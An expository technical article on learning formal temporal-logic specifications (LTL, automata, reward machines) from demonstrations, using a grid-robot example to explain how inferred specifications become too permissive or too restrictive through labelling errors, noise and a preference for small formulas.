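# Inferring formal specifications from demonstrations, and the errors that inferred specifications introduce

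## Formal specifications, and what it means to infer one

A formal specification is a precise description, in a language with fixed mathematical meaning, of which behaviours of a system are acceptable, so a computer can check a system against it. Formal methods, the field that works with these specifications, uses them mainly for verification and synthesis. Verification means proving that every behaviour of a system model satisfies a given specification. Its best-known technique, model checking, explores all the executions of a discrete model and either confirms that they satisfy the specification or produces a counterexample, an execution that violates it. Synthesis means automatically constructing a controller whose behaviour satisfies the specification. Both take the specification as an input, and neither establishes whether it is the right one. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning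 and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) covers both uses, extending from circuits and software to robotics, where the systems to check now include neural networks.

Few people can provide that input. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes writing specifications by hand as tedious and error-prone, and the shortage of usable ones as a major bottleneck for the field. Experience doesn't eliminate the errors. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people understand one common specification language, found many errors in participants' translations from English into formulas, even though some participants already wrote such formulas for a modelling tool called Electrum. They worked without the tool's own checks, which might have caught some of the mistakes. People also leave out requirements. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte,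 Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user describes a robot's task in English but omits one rule that the user's own demonstrations follow.

Many people who could not write a formula specifying a task can still perform it, or judge whether someone else has done it well. Inferring a specification means using a procedure to search a set of candidates, called the hypothesis class, for one that accounts for such demonstrations or judgements. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, suggest using the inferred specification to synthesise a controller, reward a learning agent, or monitor a system while it runs.

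### Traces, and specifications as sets of traces

Most of what follows uses a small example from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), in which a robot can move north, south, east or west on a grid. Some tiles are coloured: red for lava, yellow for a recharging point, blue for water, and brown for a place to dry off. The robot must reach a recharge tile and never touch lava. If it gets wet, it must visit a drying tile before it recharges.

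Stating this formally requires first choosing which facts about a moment matter. An atomic proposition is a basic true-or-false statement about one moment, such as "the robot is on a lava tile". The grid needs four: lava, water, drying and recharge. A labelling function maps each raw state, here a pair of coordinates, to the set of atomic propositions true in it. Propositions can also describe things other than the robot's position. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example "There is a cup on the table", which a person can make true or false while the robot stands still.

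A trace is a recorded sequence of steps, each listing the atomic propositions true at that step. If the robot crosses a plain tile, falls into water, dries off and recharges, the trace is ∅, {water}, {drying}, {recharge}, where ∅ means no proposition holds. Since a tile has at most one colour, we can write the trace more simply as *plain, water, drying, recharge*.

A specification is then the set of acceptable traces, and two specifications are the same if they contain the same traces. *Little Tricky Logic* gives the example of "x until y, and eventually y", which specifies the same traces as "x until y" alone because "until" already requires y to happen. The definition also shows how large the search is. Each step on the grid has five possible labels, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 traces of five steps, and any subset of them is a possible specification. The number of subsets, 2³¹²⁵, has 941 digits.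 No amount of recorded behaviour could narrow the possible specifications down to one by elimination, so every learning procedure restricts its hypothesis class, ranks the candidates, or does both.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for describing such sets compactly. It takes the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and adds operators that refer to time:

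- "Always", written G. The formula G ¬lava holds when the robot is on lava at no step.
- "Eventually", written F. The formula F recharge holds when the robot is on a recharge tile at some step, the present one included.
- "Next", written X. Tumova and colleagues use G(kitchen → X room) for a robot that must go to the meeting room immediately after every visit to the kitchen.
- "Until", written U. The formula ¬recharge U drying holds when the robot reaches a drying tile at some step and is on no recharge tile before that.

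Linear temporal logic (LTL) was originally defined over infinite sequences. Demonstrations are finite, so much of the work on inference uses the finite-trace version, LTLf. In LTLf, "always" means "to the end of the trace", and any "next" formula is false at the last step because no next step exists.

| Rule in words | Rule in LTL |
| --- | --- |
| Never touch lava | G ¬lava |
| Reach a recharge tile | F recharge |
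| After getting wet, dry off before recharging | G(water → ((¬recharge U drying) ∨ G ¬recharge)) |

The drying rule is clumsier as a formula than in English because it must allow for a robot that gets wet and never recharges again. The shorter formula G(water → (¬recharge U drying)) wrongly rejects the trace *recharge, water*, in which the robot recharges while dry, steps into a puddle, and the episode ends. The robot has broken no rule, but "until" requires the drying visit to happen. The formula in the table therefore adds "or it never recharges from here on". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote the rule in 2017 with operators that refer to the past: whenever the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it has not been on blue since it last visited brown. Their formula and the one in the table accept the same traces on this grid.

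### Automata, signals and rewards

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace step by step and accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. Its states make explicit the memory that a rule needs, which LTL leaves implicit. The three grid rules together need five states.

| Current state | On water | On drying | On recharge | On lava |
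| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry, not yet recharged (start) | Wet, not yet recharged | no change | Dry, recharged | Failed |
| Wet, not yet recharged | no change | Dry, not yet recharged | Failed | Failed |
| Dry, recharged (accepting) | Wet, recharged | no change | no change | Failed |
| Wet, recharged (accepting) | no change | Dry, recharged | Failed | Failed |
| Failed | no change | no change | no change | no change |

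Plain tiles don't change the machine's state. On the sequence *plain, water, drying, recharge*, the machine goes from dry to wet, back to dry, and then to "dry, recharged", so it accepts. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, but DFAs can also express some properties that LTLf cannot, such as "the robot visits water an even number of times".

Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas are built from thresholds on real-valued signals and operators with time bounds. For example, a grid rule in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) requires the distance to the nearest obstacle to be at least 1 at all times from 0 to T, the length of the demonstration. Robustness measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a rule, and a negative value means a violation. For an "always" rule, robustness is the smallest margin at any time, so distances of 3, 2, 2 and 4 give a robustness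 of 2 − 1 = 1. An inferred STL formula can have the right structure but the wrong thresholds or time bounds.

Reward machines apply formal specifications to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads atomic propositions and outputs a reward at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that should bring coffee to an office without breaking the decorations on the way. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the coffee. Reaching the office from u₁ ends the episode with a reward of 1, while stepping on a decoration in either state ends it with a reward of 0. Entering the office therefore earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it, even though the agent makes the same move in the same place. An ordinary reward function, which depends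 only on the current state and action, can't express this difference. Some later versions, including the one in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), have separate accepting states for success and rejecting states for irreparable failure.

### What counts as evidence

The records that learning procedures start from are all sequences of steps, but they differ a good deal in what they reveal about anyone's intent.

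A demonstration comes from someone pursuing a goal, so it gives evidence about the paths that person did not take. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) add a wind that pushes the robot down the grid with probability 1/32 at each move. In their example, the robot tries to go left, slips into the water, and detours to a drying tile before heading down, although a direct path to the recharge tile was open. This detour would be wasteful if the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, so it is evidence for an unstated rule. The evidence is not conclusive, because the robot would take the same path if it had to visit a drying tile before recharging whether or not it was wet.

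*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) generalises this reasoning and extends it to comparisons and corrections. It treats each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option grows with its reward. When comparing two trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂, the person picks ξ₁ with probability exp(β·r(ξ₁)) / (exp(β·r(ξ₁)) + exp(β·r(ξ₂))), where r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with higher reward. If acceptable trajectories have reward 1 and unacceptable ones 0, then β = 3 gives about a 95% chance of picking an acceptable trajectory over an unacceptable one. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced. A learner that gets this set wrong will misinterpret the choice, for instance by treating a detour as deliberate when the direct route was blocked.

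Nobody chooses a program's executions in this way. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) set out to learn the correct way to use a programming interface by watching programs use it. In its example, a program opens a network socket, accepts connections on it and should close it at the end, but one rarely taken `return` statement leaves the socket open. Most runs of this buggy program are correct. An unlabelled execution shows only what the program did, so the method relies on the assumption that common behaviour is often correct. Ammons and colleagues point out that without some such assumption, any collection of traces is compatible with any set of correct traces, and there is no basis for choosing a specification.

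Labels give direct evidence of intent, because marking a trace acceptable or unacceptable settles whether that trace belongs to the intended set. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot whose user accepts a pickup followed by a delivery and rejects a pickup and a delivery at the same step. These labels don't determine whether the user's reason is that the two events must never coincide, that every pickup needs a later delivery, or something else. Unacceptable traces are also harder to obtain than acceptable ones. Neider and Roy note that for cars and medical devices, collecting unacceptable traces may be infeasible or dangerous. With acceptable traces alone, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which accepts every trace.

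Rewards are numbers that a designer assigns to events, and a learner can identify success from them more easily than wrongdoing. In the coffee task, breaking a decoration and walking down an empty corridor both earn zero, but breaking a decoration ends the episode. A learner that sees only the rewards from a short recording cannot tell a forbidden event from one the designer did not care about.

### Two ways to be wrong

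The intended specification is the set of traces that the people concerned would accept, whether or not anyone has written it down. The inferred specification is the set that the learning procedure returns. The inferred specification is right to include the traces that are in both sets. It can be wrong in two ways, by including traces that those people would reject or by leaving out traces that they would accept.

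An inferred specification is too permissive if it accepts some trace that the intended one rejects. Suppose a learner sees the robot slip, dry off and recharge, and returns G ¬lava ∧ F recharge. The demonstration satisfies this formula, but so does the trace *water, recharge*, which the intended specification rejects because the robot recharges while wet.

An inferred specification is too restrictive if it rejects some trace that the intended one accepts. Suppose the learner takes the drying tile into account and returns G ¬lava ∧ F recharge ∧ (¬recharge U drying), which requires every robot to visit a drying tile before its first recharge. The demonstration satisfies this formula too, but the formula rejects *plain, recharge*, a valid trip by a robot that never got wet. It also accepts *drying, water, recharge*, even though the robot gets wet after visiting the drying tile and recharges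 while still wet. A single formula can therefore be both too restrictive and too permissive, so replacing the shorter formula with this one is not simply a more cautious choice.

Other authors use different names for these errors, and some compare different things. In *Semantic Guidance and Feedback for the Construction of Specifications and Implementations*, Attie, Zaraket and colleagues (2013) call a specification under-constrained when it admits a bad behaviour and over-constrained when it excludes a good one. They also sensibly include a third group of "don't care" behaviours, which a specification may admit or exclude, since people often have no view on odd cases. *SpecRL* (2026), which concerns programs in the verification language Dafny, compares a specification with the program rather than with anyone's intentions. It calls a specification "sound" if it covers everything the program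 can do and "complete" if it admits nothing else, so a sound and complete specification of a buggy program admits the buggy behaviour too. Dafny's verifier checks only soundness.

Gaps in the data tend to produce restrictive errors. *Data-Driven Abductive Inference of Library Specifications* (2021) describes a tool, Elrond, that infers how library functions behave from examples of their use. Its first specification for a stack's push operation forbade pushing a 1 onto a stack that already contained a 1. Pushing duplicates is reasonable, but the examples didn't include any. This can happen because the test generator missed the case or because that particular implementation removes duplicates.

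Restrictive errors show up only on traces that the intended specification accepts, which include all successful demonstrations. Permissive errors show up only on traces it rejects, so successful demonstrations cannot expose them. For example, a hundred recordings of robots that dry off before recharging would refute any formula that forbids the drying tile, but all of them would satisfy the formula that lets the robot recharge wet.

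## Turning recorded behaviour into traces of true and false statements

On the coloured grid, labelling only requires looking up a tile's colour. Real recordings contain joint angles, camera frames or log entries, and a labelling function must convert each moment into a set of atomic propositions before the search for a formula begins. The learner receives only these labels, so it treats labelling errors as facts about the task.

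Much of the research takes this step as given. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), for example, assumes a fixed vocabulary of propositions and a known labelling function. By contrast, the method in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) learns an automaton directly from raw observations.

### Hand-written tolerances

A hand-written labelling function usually compares a measurement with a threshold. In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) wrote one for a simulated robot arm that arranges blocks. It counts a sub-goal as reached when the average distance between the blocks and their goal positions is below 5 centimetres.

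The trace records whether the error passed this test, but not its size. A block 5.1 centimetres off gets the same label as a block on the floor, and a learner of LTL formulas can't revise the tolerance afterwards. Signal temporal logic keeps such constants in the formula, where a learner can fit them to data. This is why *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) describes it as the preferred logic in control and robotics.

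A pretrained model can replace the hand-written test. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) describes prompting a vision-language model with camera images and a list of statements such as "Cooked(patty1)". For the first images of a recording, the model may answer "True", "False" or "Unknown". One query covers the whole list, because separate queries would be much slower, though probably more accurate. A trace of true and false statements can't represent "Unknown", and converting it to "false" records a hidden event as one that didn't happen.

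### Sub-goals found by clustering

Some methods learn the propositions from the demonstrations. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) assume that experts visit sub-goals more often than other states. Each moment of a recording is a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of every block. The researchers group these numbers by hand, for instance the three coordinates of the red block, and a clustering algorithm finds the regions where those values are dense. The method discards clusters that overlap the start of a demonstration. Each remaining cluster becomes a sub-goal with a centre and a radius, and the statement "this sub-goal is reached" is true whenever the chosen coordinates lie within the radius.

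Each demonstration then becomes a sequence of sub-goals, and an automaton records the orders that occurred. Nine demonstrations of building two stacks of two blocks gave an automaton with six valid orders, which is the number possible when each bottom block must be placed before the one on top of it.

This works well for assembly, but the vocabulary can only describe places where demonstrators spent time. Careful demonstrators never touch lava, so no cluster forms there and no formula over the clusters can forbid it. The conversion also keeps only the first time a demonstration reaches each sub-goal. If the clusters on the grid were water, drying and recharge, the acceptable trace *water, drying, water, drying, recharge* and the unacceptable trace *water, drying, water, recharge* would both become *water, drying, recharge*.

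### A missing proposition

Suppose the designer of the grid's labelling function forgets "water" but includes "north", which is true in the northern half of the grid. The drying and recharge tiles are in the south. In the demonstrations, every robot that went north fell into a puddle and then dried off, while every robot that stayed south remained dry and went straight to the charger. A learner looking for a condition that separates the two groups could return G(north → ((¬recharge U drying) ∨ G ¬recharge)), which is the drying rule with "north" in place of "water".

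| What the robot did | Recorded trace | Intended rule | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fell into a northern puddle, dried off, recharged (demonstrated) | north, drying, recharge | accepts | accepts |
| Crossed dry southern tiles, recharged (demonstrated) | plain, recharge | accepts | accepts |
| Crossed dry northern tiles, recharged | north, recharge | accepts | rejects |
| Fell into a northern puddle, recharged wet | north, recharge | rejects | rejects |
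| Fell into a southern puddle, recharged wet | plain, recharge | rejects | accepts |

The learned rule is both too restrictive and too permissive. One accepted dry trip through the north would refute it, but no number of recordings could lead to the intended rule, because the trace *plain, recharge* represents both an acceptable and an unacceptable trip, as does *north, recharge*. Every formula over these propositions therefore misclassifies at least one trip in each pair.

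The remedy is a better set of propositions, but most learners can't supply one. Baert and colleagues mention a method that learns the propositions along with the formula, but it needs complete knowledge of how the environment behaves.

### Wrong thresholds

A wrong threshold changes when a statement counts as true. Suppose the grid's drying tile is a fan, and a wet robot passes it at distances of 30, 12, 4 and 20 centimetres before recharging. With a tolerance of 15 centimetres, "drying" is true at the second and third steps. With 5 centimetres, it is true only at the third. With 3 centimetres, it is never true, so the trace records a wet robot recharging, even though everyone accepts the demonstration. A learner that must fit this trace has to reject the drying rule. If the fan only works within 5 centimetres, a tolerance of 15 is too loose, because a robot that passes at 12 centimetres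 is still wet but counts as dry.

Rules that use "next" are especially sensitive to where thresholds are set. If the robot must enter the meeting room immediately after the kitchen, a threshold that marks "room" as true one step late makes a correct demonstration look like a violation.

Learned labelling functions have thresholds too, and these are harder to check. In their video-based method, Baert and colleagues use a pretrained image network to convert each frame into a list of features. The method counts a sub-goal as reached when the frame's features are close enough to those of a typical frame for that sub-goal. They tuned the cut-off for each task, from 1.9 for placing blocks to 3.0 for stacking them, but these numbers don't correspond to distances on the table. The method inferred the correct reward machine for all five tasks, but errors in the features sometimes kept it from detecting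 a correct placement, and the agent could then stall until the episode ended.

### Unfinished recordings

A recording that stops early can make the rest of the task look optional. The automaton method of Baert and colleagues marks the state at the end of every demonstration as accepting. Suppose 100 people are each recorded stacking a red block, a yellow block and then a green block, and one recording stops after the yellow block. The automaton will then also accept a tower with no green block.

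The automaton's probabilities, which are meant to capture the demonstrators' preferences, don't fix this. The method scores each accepting state by how often demonstrations entered it, including those that continued to another state. All 100 demonstrations entered the red-and-yellow state, and 99 completed the tower. The unfinished tower therefore gets a probability of 100/199, slightly higher than the finished tower's 99/199. The planner follows the most probable transitions until it reaches an accepting state, so it would stop after the yellow block.

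Runtime monitoring checks a system against its specification while the system runs. For this setting, *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) distinguishes formulas that are temporarily true or false on a trace from those that are permanently so. On the short recording, "eventually green" is only temporarily false, since a longer trace could still satisfy it. A learner could therefore require an unfinished trace to have some acceptable continuation, instead of treating it as already acceptable. This requires knowing which recordings are unfinished. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* assumes that the environment reliably marks each trace as a success, a dead end or incomplete.

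### Unreliable sensors

Even a very accurate sensor can give weak evidence about a rare event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. If it fires, the probability that the robot is at a coffee machine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

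About a third of all detections would be false alarms, because there are so many more cells without coffee.

A labelling function can apply a cut-off to this probability or pass it on to the learner. Learning was sensitive to the choice of cut-off. With sensors whose detections were right 80% of the time, a cut-off of 0.7 accepted every detection and the agent learned the task, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection and made learning impossible. The paper's own method keeps the probabilities and samples ten possible true-or-false traces from each recording. At the same 80% level, agents using this method learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. If each detection is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, three in a row are right 51% of the time and five in a row only 33%.

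Independence is a doubtful assumption. A robot that stays on one cell for three steps gets three readings of the same fact. Treating them as independent raises a 65% belief that there is coffee to about 96%, although the robot has learned very little.

### Wrong verdicts on whole traces

In other cases the trace is accurate but its verdict is wrong, as when a reviewer marks a bad run "acceptable". *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) extends a method for fitting formulas to clean traces so that it can ignore some verdicts. Given a tolerance κ, the learner returns the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the traces. It tries formulas of size 1, then size 2, and so on. At each size, a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver searches for the formula that agrees with the most verdicts. The solver must respect the syntax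 and meaning of the logic, but it may violate individual verdicts, with a penalty for each.

The researchers tested this on 148 sets of traces, flipping up to 5% of the verdicts in each. The exact learner, which must fit every verdict, exceeded its 15-minute limit on 36 sets before the flips and 124 after them. The tolerant learner with κ = 0.1 timed out on only 40 of the noisy sets, and its formulas were less than half as large on average. These results don't show how often the learner recovered the formula behind the traces.

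A learner can produce a small formula by ignoring some of the data. In an example from Gaglione and colleagues, one trace is acceptable and 99 are unacceptable, so the formula "false", which rejects every trace, misclassifies only 1% of them. For a variant of the learner that builds decision trees, they fix this by giving each class half the total weight, which raises the error of "false" to 50%.

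Reweighting doesn't protect a rare case within a class. Suppose 100 traces from the grid have correct verdicts, and four of the many unacceptable ones show a robot recharging while wet. With an error tolerance of κ = 0.05, the learner can treat those four verdicts as mistakes and return a formula with no drying rule, even though they are the only evidence for one.

### Errors inside a trace

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) covers traces that may contain errors. It assumes a known bound k on the number of true-or-false values recorded wrongly. For each observed trace, it forms the set of all traces of the same length that differ from it in at most k values. With two propositions and two steps, k = 1 gives five candidates: the observed trace and the four traces that differ from it in one value. A four-step trace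 on the grid has 16 values, so its set has 17 members for k = 1 and 137 for k = 2.

The learner looks for a small formula that fits at least one candidate in each group, though it may fail on a limited fraction of the groups. The formula fits a candidate for an acceptable trace if the candidate satisfies it, and a candidate for an unacceptable trace if the candidate violates it. Users can also list propositions that the formula must mention.

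Requiring only one candidate in the group to fit is a weak constraint. For example, the learner should infer the drying rule from the unacceptable trace *water, recharge*. With k = 1, the trace's group includes *water, plain*, in which the recharge detection was an error. That candidate already violates "eventually recharge", so the learner can return G ¬lava ∧ F recharge without penalty. The error model also doesn't fully cover the problems that motivate it. It counts a detection that arrives one step late as two wrong values, and it can't represent a lost step because every candidate has the same length as the observed trace.

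To test the learner, Fahim and colleagues generated traces from six known formulas, corrupted the traces at random, and compared three methods. The first, Flie, is the MaxSAT learner of Gaglione and colleagues. The second, Modified Flie, adds the list of required propositions. The third, the robust learner, uses both the list and the groups.

| Original formula | Flie | Modified Flie | Robust learner | Error in the robust learner's formula |
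| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G(x₁ → G x₀) | ¬x₁ | x₁ → G x₀ | G(x₁ → x₀) | too permissive |
| F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) | x₁ | (x₀ → x₁) U x₁ | ¬x₀ U x₁ | too restrictive |
| G ¬x₀ | G x₀ | ¬x₀ | ¬x₀ | too permissive |
| G ¬x₀ ∨ F(x₀ ∧ F x₁) | X x₀ | x₁ → X x₀ | (x₁ → x₀) U x₀ | both |
| F x₀ | x₀ | x₀ | x₀ | too restrictive |
| F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁) | x₁ | x₀ U x₁ | x₀ U x₁ | too restrictive |

No method recovered any of the six. According to the paper, the robust learner recovered part of the temporal structure in five cases, but two of its formulas, ¬x₀ and x₀, have no temporal operator and constrain only the first step. In the two rows that begin with F x₁, the robust learner dropped the condition "if x₁ ever happens", so its formulas reject every trace in which x₁ never occurs, much as the shorter drying formula rejected a robot that got wet and never recharged again.

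Flie's formulas are clearly the worst, but most of the improvement over them comes from the list of required propositions. Modified Flie and the robust learner specify the same traces in four of the six rows, including the second, where their formulas are written differently but are equivalent. In the first row, each omits one of the two "always" operators, and it is hard to say which omission is worse. Fahim and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave a formal measure of distance between specifications to future work.

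Their other test used the rule that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. Under three of the four patterns of corruption, the robust learner returned G(AC → occupied), which means that the air conditioning runs only in occupied rooms. This formula reverses the implication and omits the temperature. An air conditioner that never switches on satisfies it, even when the room is hot and occupied.

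## Fitting temporal-logic formulas to example traces

Even with a correct labelling function, complete recordings and correct verdicts, the learner must choose among all the formulas that agree with the traces. It usually chooses the smallest.

### How a solver finds the smallest formula

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, measure the size of a formula by its number of distinct subformulas. The formula ¬recharge U drying has size 4, because its subformulas are recharge, ¬recharge, drying and the formula itself. For each size, their method uses a SAT solver to check whether any formula of that size accepts all the acceptable traces and rejects all the unacceptable ones. A SAT solver is a program that searches for true-or-false values of variables that satisfy a list of constraints, and it can often handle millions of variables.

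The encoding represents the formula's syntax as n numbered nodes, one for each subformula. Some of the variables record which proposition or operator labels each node and which nodes are its children. Constraints give every node exactly one label and require each child to have a lower number than its parent. Node 1 is always a proposition, and node n is the whole formula.

The other variables, one for each node at each step of each trace, are true if the node's subformula holds at that step. Further constraints tie these values to the labels. A "next" node is true at a step exactly when its child is true at the following step, and it is false at the last step. An "until" node is true at a step if its right child is true at that step or a later one, and its left child is true at every step from the current one until then. Finally, node n must be true at the first step of every acceptable trace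 and false at the first step of every unacceptable one.

Take one acceptable trace from the grid, *water, drying, recharge*, and one unacceptable trace, *water, recharge*. These values satisfy all the constraints for n = 4:

| Node | Label | Steps 1–3 of the acceptable trace | Steps 1–2 of the unacceptable trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | recharge | false, false, true | false, true |
| 2 | ¬ (node 1) | true, true, false | true, false |
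| 3 | drying | false, true, false | false, false |
| 4 | (node 2) U (node 3) | true, true, false | false, false |

The solver would never reach this formula, because the method starts at n = 1 and stops at the first size that has a solution. No formula works at n = 1, because a single proposition only describes the first step and both traces start in water. Two formulas work at n = 2, F drying and X drying, and the solver returns whichever it finds first. Both are too restrictive because they require even a dry robot to visit a drying tile, and both allow the robot to enter lava. The three intended rules together have 15 distinct subformulas.

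The search always ends if no trace is labeled both acceptable and unacceptable. For any two traces with different labels, a chain of "next" operators can point to the first step where they differ, and combining these formulas separates the whole sample. Neider and Roy point out that the problem is therefore trivial unless the search must find a smallest formula. The combined formula only lists differences between the sample traces, so it is useless for judging new ones.

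### The cost of the search

Finding a smallest formula is hard in the worst case. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) classifies the versions of the problem without "until" or negation. With a fixed set of labels, a polynomial-time algorithm exists if the available operators include none of four pairs: "next" with "and", "next" with "or", "eventually" with "and", and "always" with "or". Any of these pairs makes the problem NP-complete, even with only two or three possible labels per step, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP.

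In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) extend the analysis to "until". They show that learning is NP-complete if formulas can use two-part operators such as "and" or "until" any number of times, but takes only polynomial time if the number of uses has a fixed limit.

Many tools therefore don't guarantee a smallest formula. Neider and Gavran's second algorithm combines the solver with decision trees and can handle hundreds of examples, but its formulas may be larger than necessary. Some of the newer neural-network methods that Neider and Roy survey don't even guarantee that the formula fits the examples.

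### Size is a property of the notation

Preferring small formulas is a reasonable way to avoid overfitting the example traces. But a formula's small size isn't evidence that it captures what anyone wants, because a specification is a set of traces, and size is a property of the formula used to describe that set.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure a formula's size. Mascle and colleagues count every occurrence of a symbol, while Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas. The formula (a U X b) ∨ X b has five distinct subformulas but seven symbols, because X b appears twice. The formula X X X X X a has six of each. If both fitted the same data, the first would be the smaller fit by distinct subformulas and the second by symbols.

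The vocabulary matters more. The drying rule has nine distinct subformulas when written with the propositions water, drying and recharge. If the designer of the labelling function had included the proposition "the robot is wet", the same rule would be G(wet → ¬recharge), which has five. The user would accept the same behaviour in either case, but a learner that prefers small formulas would be much more likely to return the rule with the second vocabulary.

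*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. The acceptable trace starts in A and then stays in B. The unacceptable one starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A learner might return A ∧ X G B, which requires the robot to start in A and stay in B from then on, although the developer only wanted to stop it from getting stuck in R. The smaller formula A also fits both traces, but it constrains only the first step, so it still allows the robot to get stuck in R.

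### Learning from acceptable traces alone

If a learner is given only acceptable traces, the smallest formula that fits them is always "true", and removing that constant from the language doesn't help much. Zhang and colleagues consider a program in which two processes take turns using a shared resource. Given a trace of this program, a learner might return the formula "process 0 is at its first instruction". Every execution starts there, so more traces can't refute the formula.

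ATLAS lets the user restrict the form of the formula. In an example with two processes that share a resource, it was asked for an "always" formula that had no other temporal operators and mentioned the critical sections (the code that uses the resource) as much as possible. ATLAS returned the rule that the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. The rule is useful, but the analyst had to know roughly what it looked like in advance.

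Choosing the strictest formula instead of the smallest causes the opposite problem, because the strictest formula accepts only the recorded traces. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, combine the two preferences, adapting a method that Avellaneda and Petrenko had introduced for automata in 2018. Given a set of acceptable traces and a size bound n, they look for a formula φ that meets two conditions:

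1. φ accepts every given trace and has size at most n.
2. No formula that meets the first condition is strictly stronger than φ. A strictly stronger formula rejects everything that φ rejects and at least one trace that φ accepts.

Several formulas can meet both conditions, since two formulas may each accept traces that the other rejects. The method returns one of them.

### Three traces and six formulas

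Suppose each step has exactly one of two labels, a or b, and someone accepts the traces *a b*, *a a b* and *a b a b*. All six formulas in this table accept all three. The last four columns show whether each formula accepts other, unrecorded traces.

| Formula | Meaning | Size | *b* | *a* | *a b a* | *a b b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | the first step is a | 1 | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
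| F b | b happens at some step | 2 | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| G(a → F b) | every a has a b somewhere after it | 5 | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| F(a ∧ X b) | at some point, b comes directly after a | 5 | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| G(b → ¬X b) | b never happens twice in a row | 5 | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| ¬X X X X(a ∨ b) | the trace has at most four steps | 8 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

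These four unseen traces separate all fifteen pairs of formulas:

- The trace *b* separates a and F(a ∧ X b) from the other four formulas.
- The trace *a* separates a from F(a ∧ X b). It also separates both F b and G(a → F b) from both G(b → ¬X b) and the four-step limit.
- The trace *a b a* separates F b from G(a → F b).
- The trace *a b b* separates G(b → ¬X b) from the four-step limit.

With a size bound of 2, both a and F b meet the conditions of Roy and colleagues, because each fits the data and no fitting formula within the bound is strictly stronger than either. With a sufficiently large bound, the only answer is a formula that accepts only the three recorded traces and so rejects *a b a b a b*. The bound therefore controls how far the learner generalises, and the recordings do not determine what it should be.

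### The counterexample loop

To find a formula that meets both conditions, Roy and colleagues use a loop that generates its own unacceptable traces. It starts with "true" as the current formula φ and an empty list N of unacceptable traces. In each round, the solver proposes a formula φ′ within the size bound that accepts all the recorded traces and rejects everything in N. The algorithm then compares φ′ with φ:

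- If they accept the same traces, it discards φ′ and prevents the solver from proposing it again.
- If φ′ is strictly stronger, φ′ becomes the current formula. The algorithm adds to N a trace that φ accepts and φ′ rejects, which rules out φ.
- Otherwise, φ′ accepts some trace that φ rejects. The algorithm adds that trace to N, which rules out φ′.

The loop ends when the solver finds no more candidate formulas. The current formula always rejects all of N, so any strictly stronger formula would too, and would still be a candidate. If no candidates remain, no strictly stronger formula exists within the bound.

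On the three traces with a bound of 2, the result depends on which formula the solver proposes first. If it starts with F b, the algorithm must find a trace that "true" accepts and F b rejects, such as *a*. Adding *a* to N rules out the formula a, and the loop ends with F b. If the solver starts with the formula a instead, the algorithm may add *b*, which rules out F b, and the loop ends with a. In both cases the algorithm adds the trace to continue its search. Nobody has judged either trace unacceptable, and the intended specification might accept both.

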